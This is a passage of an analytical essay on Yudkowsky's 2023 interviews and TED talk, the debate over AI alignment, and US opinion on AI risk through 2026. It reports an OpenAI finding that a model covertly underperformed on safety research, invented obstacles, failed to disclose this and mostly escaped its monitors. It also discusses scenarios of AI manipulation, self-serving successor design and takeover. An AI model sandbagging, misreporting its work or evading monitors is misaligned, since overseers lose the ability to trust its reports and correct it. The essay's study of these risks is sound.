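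Patel raised the same objection, mentioning that engineers had used the same training method, in which people rate a model's answers, on successive generations of GPT. Yudkowsky said each larger model had gone wrong in new ways. Patel compared this to the Apollo programme, which learned from its early disasters. Yudkowsky moved one hand slowly to show how fast people were learning and the other quickly to show how fast AI was improving.

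Lessons from weak systems can still help with strong ones, although Yudkowsky is right that a good record with the weak ones proves little about the strong. Engineers who have seen several generations go wrong know what to look for in the next, and they have less to guess if each generation is only a little stronger than the last. How much this helps depends mainly on the size of those steps, and Yudkowsky had just admitted that he expected AI to stay near the human level for longer than he used to think.

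### Does human text make a humanlike mind?

Patel and Fridman both thought that a system trained on human writing should end up somewhat human. Yudkowsky compared such a system to an actor, and said that nobody thinks the woman who plays Buffy the Vampire Slayer has turned into Buffy. Patel suggested comparing it to a child instead, since children whose parents teach them to be nice usually become nice rather than pretending for 20 years. Yudkowsky replied that his parents had tried to raise him as an Orthodox Jew, and he had learned to give the right answers without believing them. When Patel pointed out that most children keep their parents' religion, Yudkowsky said this was because the religions that survive are the ones that suit people, and that a religion invented by aliens would lose far more of the children raised in it.

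Patel then argued that gradient descent tends to favour simple solutions, and that a mind that is nice is simpler than one that has other aims and pretends to be nice. Yudkowsky answered that a language model is trained to predict everyone on the internet, not to be one particular person, and that it has to switch between people within a few words, which no human has to do. He said that to predict how a clever person plans, the model must contain something that can plan about as well, and he doubted that it would use that ability only for imitation.

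This is a strong argument against assuming that a language model is a kind of person. It is weaker against the systems people use, because after training a model to predict text, companies train it further to play a single helpful character. Yudkowsky thought this extra training would teach a model to win approval, by manipulating people if necessary. He may be right, but that is a different argument from the one about actors.

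When Patel asked whether human text at least improved the odds, Yudkowsky said that it might make success ten times more likely, "0% instead of 0%". Patel objected that being wary is different from having no hope, and that if nobody knows what goes on inside these systems, Yudkowsky doesn't either. Patel had the stronger argument, because Yudkowsky's examples show several ways a model could differ from the people it imitates, but not that nearly all models would differ or that nearly every such difference would be fatal.

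Fridman had less success with the point, partly because Yudkowsky wanted him to imagine something else first. Yudkowsky asked him to picture himself in a box, connected to the internet of an alien civilisation whose people were much slower and stupider than he was, and to say what he would do. The exercise conveys well how helpless the aliens would be, but one listener noticed that it assumes the person in the box is a stranger to everyone outside. A very fast human among slow humans might be just as powerful and not want to get rid of them.

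### Asking AI to solve alignment

In TIME, Yudkowsky wrote that OpenAI intended to have a future AI do "our AI alignment homework", and that hearing this should be enough to make any sensible person panic. Patel thought the plan was reasonable. He argued that checking an answer is much easier than finding one in most fields, so people could let an AI of roughly human ability propose solutions and then check them.

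Yudkowsky accepted this for most fields but not for alignment. A laboratory can check an AI's prediction of how a protein folds, but the final test of an AI's method for keeping a superintelligence friendly is to build the superintelligence. Training the AI on people's approval would make things worse, since it would learn which arguments win people over, including wrong ones. Asking for a mathematical proof wouldn't help, because the hard part is stating a theorem that really means the AI is safe. He also pointed out that he and Paul Christiano, a much more optimistic alignment researcher, had disagreed in public for ten years, and onlookers still couldn't tell who was right, even though both were honest humans.

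Patel replied that it would be easier to decide between them if each put forward something concrete. One commenter on *Eliezer on the Lunar Society podcast*, a LessWrong post about the interview, wanted a complete paper from Yudkowsky, with definitions and references, that people could cite and attack.

Patel also brought up Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. Oppenheimer was brilliant and later had regrets, but he did the job and didn't use it to pursue a secret aim. Yudkowsky said that Oppenheimer couldn't have gotten much more of what he wanted by sabotaging the bomb, while an AI that designs another AI could make the new one serve it. This is a good answer, but it assumes the AI is skilled enough to hide such a scheme and has a reason to want one.

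There is now some evidence on this, and it is mixed. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to find mistakes in code written by other models. For naturally occurring mistakes, people preferred the models' criticisms to those of human reviewers in 63% of cases. The models sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, but people and models working together did this less than the models alone. So AI can help people check AI, at least where someone can run the code to see whether a criticism is right.

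OpenAI's report *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published on 4 November 2026, is much less encouraging. Staff had seen its model GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when it was presented as research to make AI more capable. The model didn't disclose that it was doing worse work. The drop coincided with ethical doubts by the model, and OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many such tasks, like teaching models to evade monitors. The company's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The gap grew during training, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

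This supports Yudkowsky in two ways. Monitors missed covertly poor work, which is an example of the difficulty with checking that he described. OpenAI had also found almost no such gap in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so good behaviour in one generation didn't carry over to the next. The finding also undermines the comparison with Oppenheimer, who had doubts but still built the bomb properly. But doing poor work because of ethical doubts is very different from plotting to seize power. Staff also noticed the problem, and the matched tasks showed how large it was. Experiments like this are possible because the models are still too weak to do much damage.

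Yudkowsky made an exception that weakens his case. He told Patel that in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, people can see whether a result is good, and he suggested offering $100 billion in prizes for it. If people can check the results, they can let AI do some of the work. This suggests that AI can speed up the parts of alignment research that people know how to check, but they do not yet know how to check whether a method will hold for a superintelligence.

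### Smarter people as the way out

Patel asked what people would be waiting for during a halt. Yudkowsky's answer was human intelligence enhancement, to make people clever enough to solve alignment themselves. He had adults in mind because there would be no time to raise genetically engineered children. Researchers would compare people's genes with their achievements in life, work out which proteins made the difference and give those to adults. This was why his TIME article exempted biology. He preferred enhanced people to an AI because they start out with human feelings, and because a treatment that went wrong would probably do so visibly, for instance by causing psychosis.

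He called this a Hail Mary pass, a desperate last attempt, and mentioned others, such as scanning brains to run as software or releasing a billion kind and sensible chatbots on Twitter. He thought a 15-year halt might be enough for a crash programme in enhancement, though a five-year halt would be far easier to sustain. He later gave an interview devoted to the subject, The Trajectory's *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*.

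The plan's obvious gap is that nobody knows how to make a healthy adult much more intelligent. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI which understood biology could help, but he told Patel that a really smart one would probably also kill everyone. Biologists without such an AI might need much longer than 15 years. The case for a halt doesn't depend on this plan, though. A halt would also give researchers time to understand existing AI systems, which may be the better reason for it.

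Logan Bartlett, a technology investor, also asked Yudkowsky for the most optimistic path to survival when he interviewed him in May. In the episode, *Eliezer Yudkowsky (AI Safety Expert) Explains How AI Could Destroy Humanity*, Bartlett asked why companies couldn't develop AI first and fix the problems afterwards. Most technologies have become safe that way, and this was probably his best objection. Yudkowsky's usual answer, that nobody would be alive to fix the last problem, applies only to a failure that kills everyone. It gives no reason to expect companies to handle the smaller, earlier problems badly, and fixing those might show them how to avoid the last one.

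### The TED talk

Yudkowsky got his TED invitation on a Friday and spoke for six minutes without slides. He said he had more or less founded the field of alignment two decades earlier and believed he had failed. His "wild guess" was that superintelligence was zero to two breakthroughs away, each as big as the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

With so little time, he asked his audience to accept less than he had asked of podcast listeners. They only had to expect that the first really critical attempt wouldn't go well, given that nobody understood the systems and nobody had an engineering plan that he could even criticise. This is probably the most persuasive form of his argument, because it doesn't depend on specific predictions such as diamondoid bacteria or tiny pseudo-humans. It gives people good reason to stop and make a plan, but it doesn't show that "we all just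 die", which he told them he expected.

The host asked how an AI confined to computers could destroy humanity. Yudkowsky said that if someone sent the design of an air conditioner back to the 11th century, people might manage to build it but would still be surprised when cold air came out, because they didn't know the law of nature behind it. He then offered a few guesses, such as a virus that gives people a cold and makes them easier to persuade. The analogy is a fair reason for not giving details, but it can't show that such inventions exist, or that an AI could develop them without years of experiments that people would notice.

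The host's better question was why an AI would want to do this, since it has no envy or anger. Bartlett eventually asked much the same thing. Yudkowsky answered much as he had on Bankless, but he now explained that a single desire the AI could never fully satisfy would be enough, such as a desire for more and more tiny molecular squiggles. He added that it might also kill people to stop them from building a rival superintelligence.

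The argument works for an AI with such a desire. But people want many things only up to a point, and most of the jobs that companies give AI systems, such as fixing a program or booking a flight, have an end. Yudkowsky would reply that a complicated mind has many desires and that one limitless desire is enough. That is plausible for something shaped by training in ways nobody understands, but it is a guess about what training produces, and he had no time to defend it in six minutes.

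## From 2023 to 2026: public awareness and backlash

The TIME article came up at a White House press briefing within a day. On 30 March 2023, the Fox News reporter Peter Doocy asked President Biden's press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether the government would regulate AI as the signatories of the pause letter wanted. She referred him to principles the White House had released the previous October. Doocy then told her that an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was predicting that "literally everyone on Earth will die" without an indefinite pause, and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. People laughed. Doocy admitted that it sounded crazy, but asked whether it was. Jean-Pierre said the administration had a comprehensive process in place, and thanked him for the drama.

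The transcript published by The American Presidency Project shows that Jean-Pierre took Doocy's question, although some later accounts say a reporter asked Biden himself. Doocy also asked whether Biden was worried about AI becoming self-aware. Nobody in the transcript names Yudkowsky, but Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* identified him. Jean-Pierre answered that the White House had seen "the letter", so she may not have realised that Doocy was now quoting a different and much more radical document.

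The exchange shows that the article spread quickly, but not that anyone in government took it seriously. Asher (2023) covered the exchange for the Independent in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks*. Other journalists focused on the airstrike passage. Vice ran a story on 31 March with a headline that described Yudkowsky as preferring nuclear war to advanced AI, and the New Yorker quoted the same passage in May.

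Later in 2023, TIME put Yudkowsky on its list of the 100 most influential people in AI. The magazine had published his article, so it was not a neutral judge of the article's importance. TIME reported that he had become slightly more optimistic as concern about AI went mainstream, though he still put the chance of extinction at 99%.

### What the polls can and can't show

The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth". It asked a very large sample five days after the TIME article (YouGov, 2023) and asked again that November (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs reported the result for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) reported two more results.

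| Date | People asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | 37% |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |

If the tour made Americans more afraid of extinction, the effect didn't last. Concern was lower in November 2023 than in April, and lower still a year later. The smaller samples have a margin of error of about four points, so the first drop may be due to chance, but the fall from 46% to 36% is too large to explain that way. The series has no result from before the Bankless interview, so it can't show whether Yudkowsky's first appearances raised concern. Concern rose again in June 2025, before his book was published.

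The wording makes the answers hard to interpret. Someone might be very concerned about extinction because they think it is likely, or because it would be terrible even if very unlikely. In a second poll in April 2023, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of human extinction worried more people than AI did.

Answers to a broader question changed a lot in 2023. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in late July and early August 2023, and has stayed within two points of that since. The tour took place almost entirely between those two surveys.

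Yudkowsky's influence is hard to measure because other major AI events happened in the same period. ChatGPT was two weeks old at the time of the December survey. GPT-4 and the pause letter followed in March, and at the start of May Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, announced that he had left Google and could now speak freely about the dangers of AI. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

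The statement gave no probability and didn't ask for a halt, so people who thought Yudkowsky far too gloomy could sign it. It probably did more than his interviews to make extinction a respectable subject, because some signatories were building the technology. Yudkowsky may have influenced a few of them, but through his work over the previous 20 years rather than the interviews.

There are other reasons to doubt that the tour caused much of the change in the Pew figures. ChatGPT had several hundred times as many users as the Bankless interview had recorded YouTube views. Concern also rose more among people aged 65 and over (16 points) than among those under 30 (13 points), though podcasts about cryptocurrency and technology probably had few older listeners. The YouGov and Pew questions don't isolate Yudkowsky's effect, which would require comparing people who had heard him with similar people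 who hadn't.

### Allies who wanted another messenger

Some of the people who most agreed with Yudkowsky thought he was doing harm. A copy of his TED talk appeared on a TEDx channel in May 2023, two months before the official video, and LessWrong readers began to argue about it. One said that Yudkowsky was the reason they worked on AI safety, and called him one of the smartest people alive. But this reader thought his manner made people look for reasons to disagree, feared that having him as the public face of the movement would be "devastating", and said he should improve rapidly or step aside.

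Another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky's TED audience had laughed uneasily but had also given him a standing ovation. This reader thought people trusted him because he was blunt, showed emotion and wasn't trying to impress anyone. The reader argued that nobody expects a scientist who warns of disaster to be a polished speaker, and that a smoother one might seem to have an ulterior motive. The critic called this an excellent point and agreed that Yudkowsky had sounded condescending elsewhere but not at TED.

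They also disputed whether he was polarising. A third reader thought he avoided divisive statements better than Hinton, who made clearly political remarks. The critic worried about a split over AI itself rather than between parties, and had noticed that opponents got angry about Yudkowsky's statements in particular. This is weak evidence because, as the critic admitted, Yudkowsky was also the loudest voice. Somebody else suggested polarising people deliberately so that one side would support AI safety out of loyalty. The critic replied that governments were unlikely to regulate if half the experts were against it.

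The most useful suggestion came from a reader who wanted Yudkowsky to keep the comparison with chess but drop the nanotechnology and the "squiggle maximizer", which made the danger sound like science fiction or a joke. Yudkowsky could have done this without weakening his argument, which depends on neither example. The ovation for his TED talk is less informative than his defenders hoped, because TED attendees are not typical voters.

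The argument resumed in May 2026, after Yudkowsky accepted $10,000 to appear on the show Doom Debates against an anonymous man presented as the director of an AI laboratory. His opponent interrupted, shouted and swore, and told him that agreeing to the debate had been a mistake. A supporter of AI safety also thought it had been a mistake, and published a plea for Yudkowsky to stop making public appearances. The supporter argued that respected people are choosy about whom they debate, and that Yudkowsky, who has no degree and had worn a steampunk outfit, could not risk looking ridiculous. The plea received only two comments. One commenter disliked its tone but thought Yudkowsky had also been unprepared and defensive on Ezra Klein's podcast.

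Yudkowsky had said he might change how he presented himself, or more likely withdraw from public view, if it ever looked like a matter of life and death. The supporter found this self-defeating. It also fits badly with Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" post, in which doubling humanity's odds of survival counts for just as much when the odds are tiny. By that reasoning, he ought to wear a plainer jacket if it would improve the odds at all. It might not, since an eccentric who clearly believes what he says may get more attention than a well-dressed spokesman.

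### Accelerationists and investors

On 6 June 2023, Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, published *Why AI Will Save the World*, the best-known attack on the idea of AI extinction. He argued that AI is code that people write, own and control, and that it will no more come alive and want to kill us than a toaster will. He divided those calling for restrictions into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the danger, and "bootleggers", who would profit from the rules. The names refer to the two groups that gained from Prohibition in the United States. He also asked what evidence could show that the believers were wrong.

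Andreessen aimed most of this criticism at everyone who worried about extinction, including the company heads who had signed the statement a week earlier. He was clearly targeting Yudkowsky only when he complained that some believers would go as far as airstrikes on data centres and nuclear war.

Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster is a poor one. The chess program Stockfish isn't alive and doesn't want anything in the ordinary sense, but it beats every human player. The question is whether people will build systems that pursue aims in the world as effectively as Stockfish pursues checkmate, and companies are now trying to. Andreessen's point about bootleggers may explain why some people say AI is dangerous, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, and he had a financial interest of his own. Dwarkesh Patel, who is not a follower of Yudkowsky, also rejected Andreessen's argument in a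 published reply, *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI*.

In October Andreessen added a moral accusation in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which says that slowing AI down will lead to deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder". The language is overheated, but delay does have a downside. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean six million more deaths. One percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive, so a year's delay would be worth it if it lowered the risk by more than about 0.075 percentage points. Someone who thinks the risk is practically zero can reasonably reject the delay, but someone who puts it at 5%, as Quintin Pope did, should accept it if the year is at all likely to be useful.

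### The charge of distraction

Another group of critics thought talk of extinction helped the AI companies. On 31 March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two others, who had together written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, responded to the pause letter. They argued that imagined future catastrophes drew attention away from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data without permission and flooding the internet with synthetic text and images. They wanted regulators to make companies disclose how they build their systems and take responsibility for the results.

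They were criticising the letter and the philosophy behind it, not Yudkowsky's article, and their complaint only partly applies to him. He spent almost all his time on extinction, but he didn't make the companies look good, and a worldwide halt to large training runs would hurt the companies more than any disclosure rule would.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three experiments with more than 10,000 people in total, they showed some participants news about catastrophic risks from AI. These participants became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which they still took more seriously. Readers seem able to worry about both, but talk of extinction could still crowd out other problems in newspapers and parliaments, where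 space and time are limited.

### MIRI's new strategy and the 2025 book

In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI explained why it was turning to public communication. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, so the best remaining hope was an international agreement to stop AI development. It also thought the public and politicians had become much more willing to listen. Although some allies had wanted a softer messenger, MIRI said a few months later that it aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development, and that it would say so bluntly instead of asking for something milder.

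The largest product of the new strategy was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published on 16 September 2025. It became a New York Times bestseller and was endorsed by Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, and the actor Stephen Fry. Reviewers were more divided. New Scientist rejected the book's conclusion in its headline. Clara Collier, writing in the magazine Asterisk, was sympathetic to worries about AI but thought that the argument still relied on a sudden leap in AI's abilities and that Yudkowsky and Soares did little to defend this assumption, an objection close to Robin Hanson's from 2023.

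In November 2025 Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants AI to automate work, took up Andreessen's question about evidence. Their essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on analogies and thought experiments, and that their theory is compatible with whatever today's systems do. Under that theory, a model's bad behavior confirms the danger, and a model that behaves well may be pretending or may not yet be powerful enough for its real aims to matter.

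The charge that Yudkowsky's view can't be tested is partly fair. He has made some predictions that could fail, such as the order of events he gave on Bankless, and he told Patel what would have made him more hopeful. But his central claim is about the first system powerful enough to kill everyone, and no experiment on a weaker system can settle it. His defenders can reasonably reply that he isn't evading tests, because some dangers can't be tested safely in advance. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't justify 99% confidence, since the harder it is to get evidence, the less certain anyone should be in either direction.

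### Opinion in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, large majorities of Americans told pollsters they were worried about AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. That figure is not comparable with YouGov's 43% from the year before, because "could potentially threaten" is much easier to agree with than "will cause the end". In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% said extinction from AI was likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

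Only 6% of the voters in that poll named AI as one of their two most important issues, so most of those who thought extinction likely ranked at least two other issues above it. Yudkowsky's main claim has spread much further than his sense of urgency. Perhaps these voters don't see what a politician could do about AI, or they told the pollster "likely" without much conviction.

His remedy has partial support. When the Quinnipiac University Poll gave people four options for what American companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Even the option chosen by the 30% was milder than Yudkowsky's indefinite worldwide ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too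 fast* (Bull, 2026) reported that 64% thought AI was moving too quickly. But 86% in the Quinnipiac poll would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down, which would have been an ambitious policy in 2023.

People's reasons for concern also differ from Yudkowsky's. In the same poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Jobs are also a large part of the worry. Pew Research Center found that 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

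The political split that some of Yudkowsky's allies feared has emerged since 2023. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about extinction that year. By 2026, the figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. It is hard to blame Yudkowsky for this gap, since it opened after his tour and came almost entirely from liberals becoming more worried.

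In a September YouGov poll, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quotes Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen as wanting to "pump the brakes" until there are rules, mandatory safeguards and thorough testing. The kind of treaty Yudkowsky wants would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over many Republicans to pass one.
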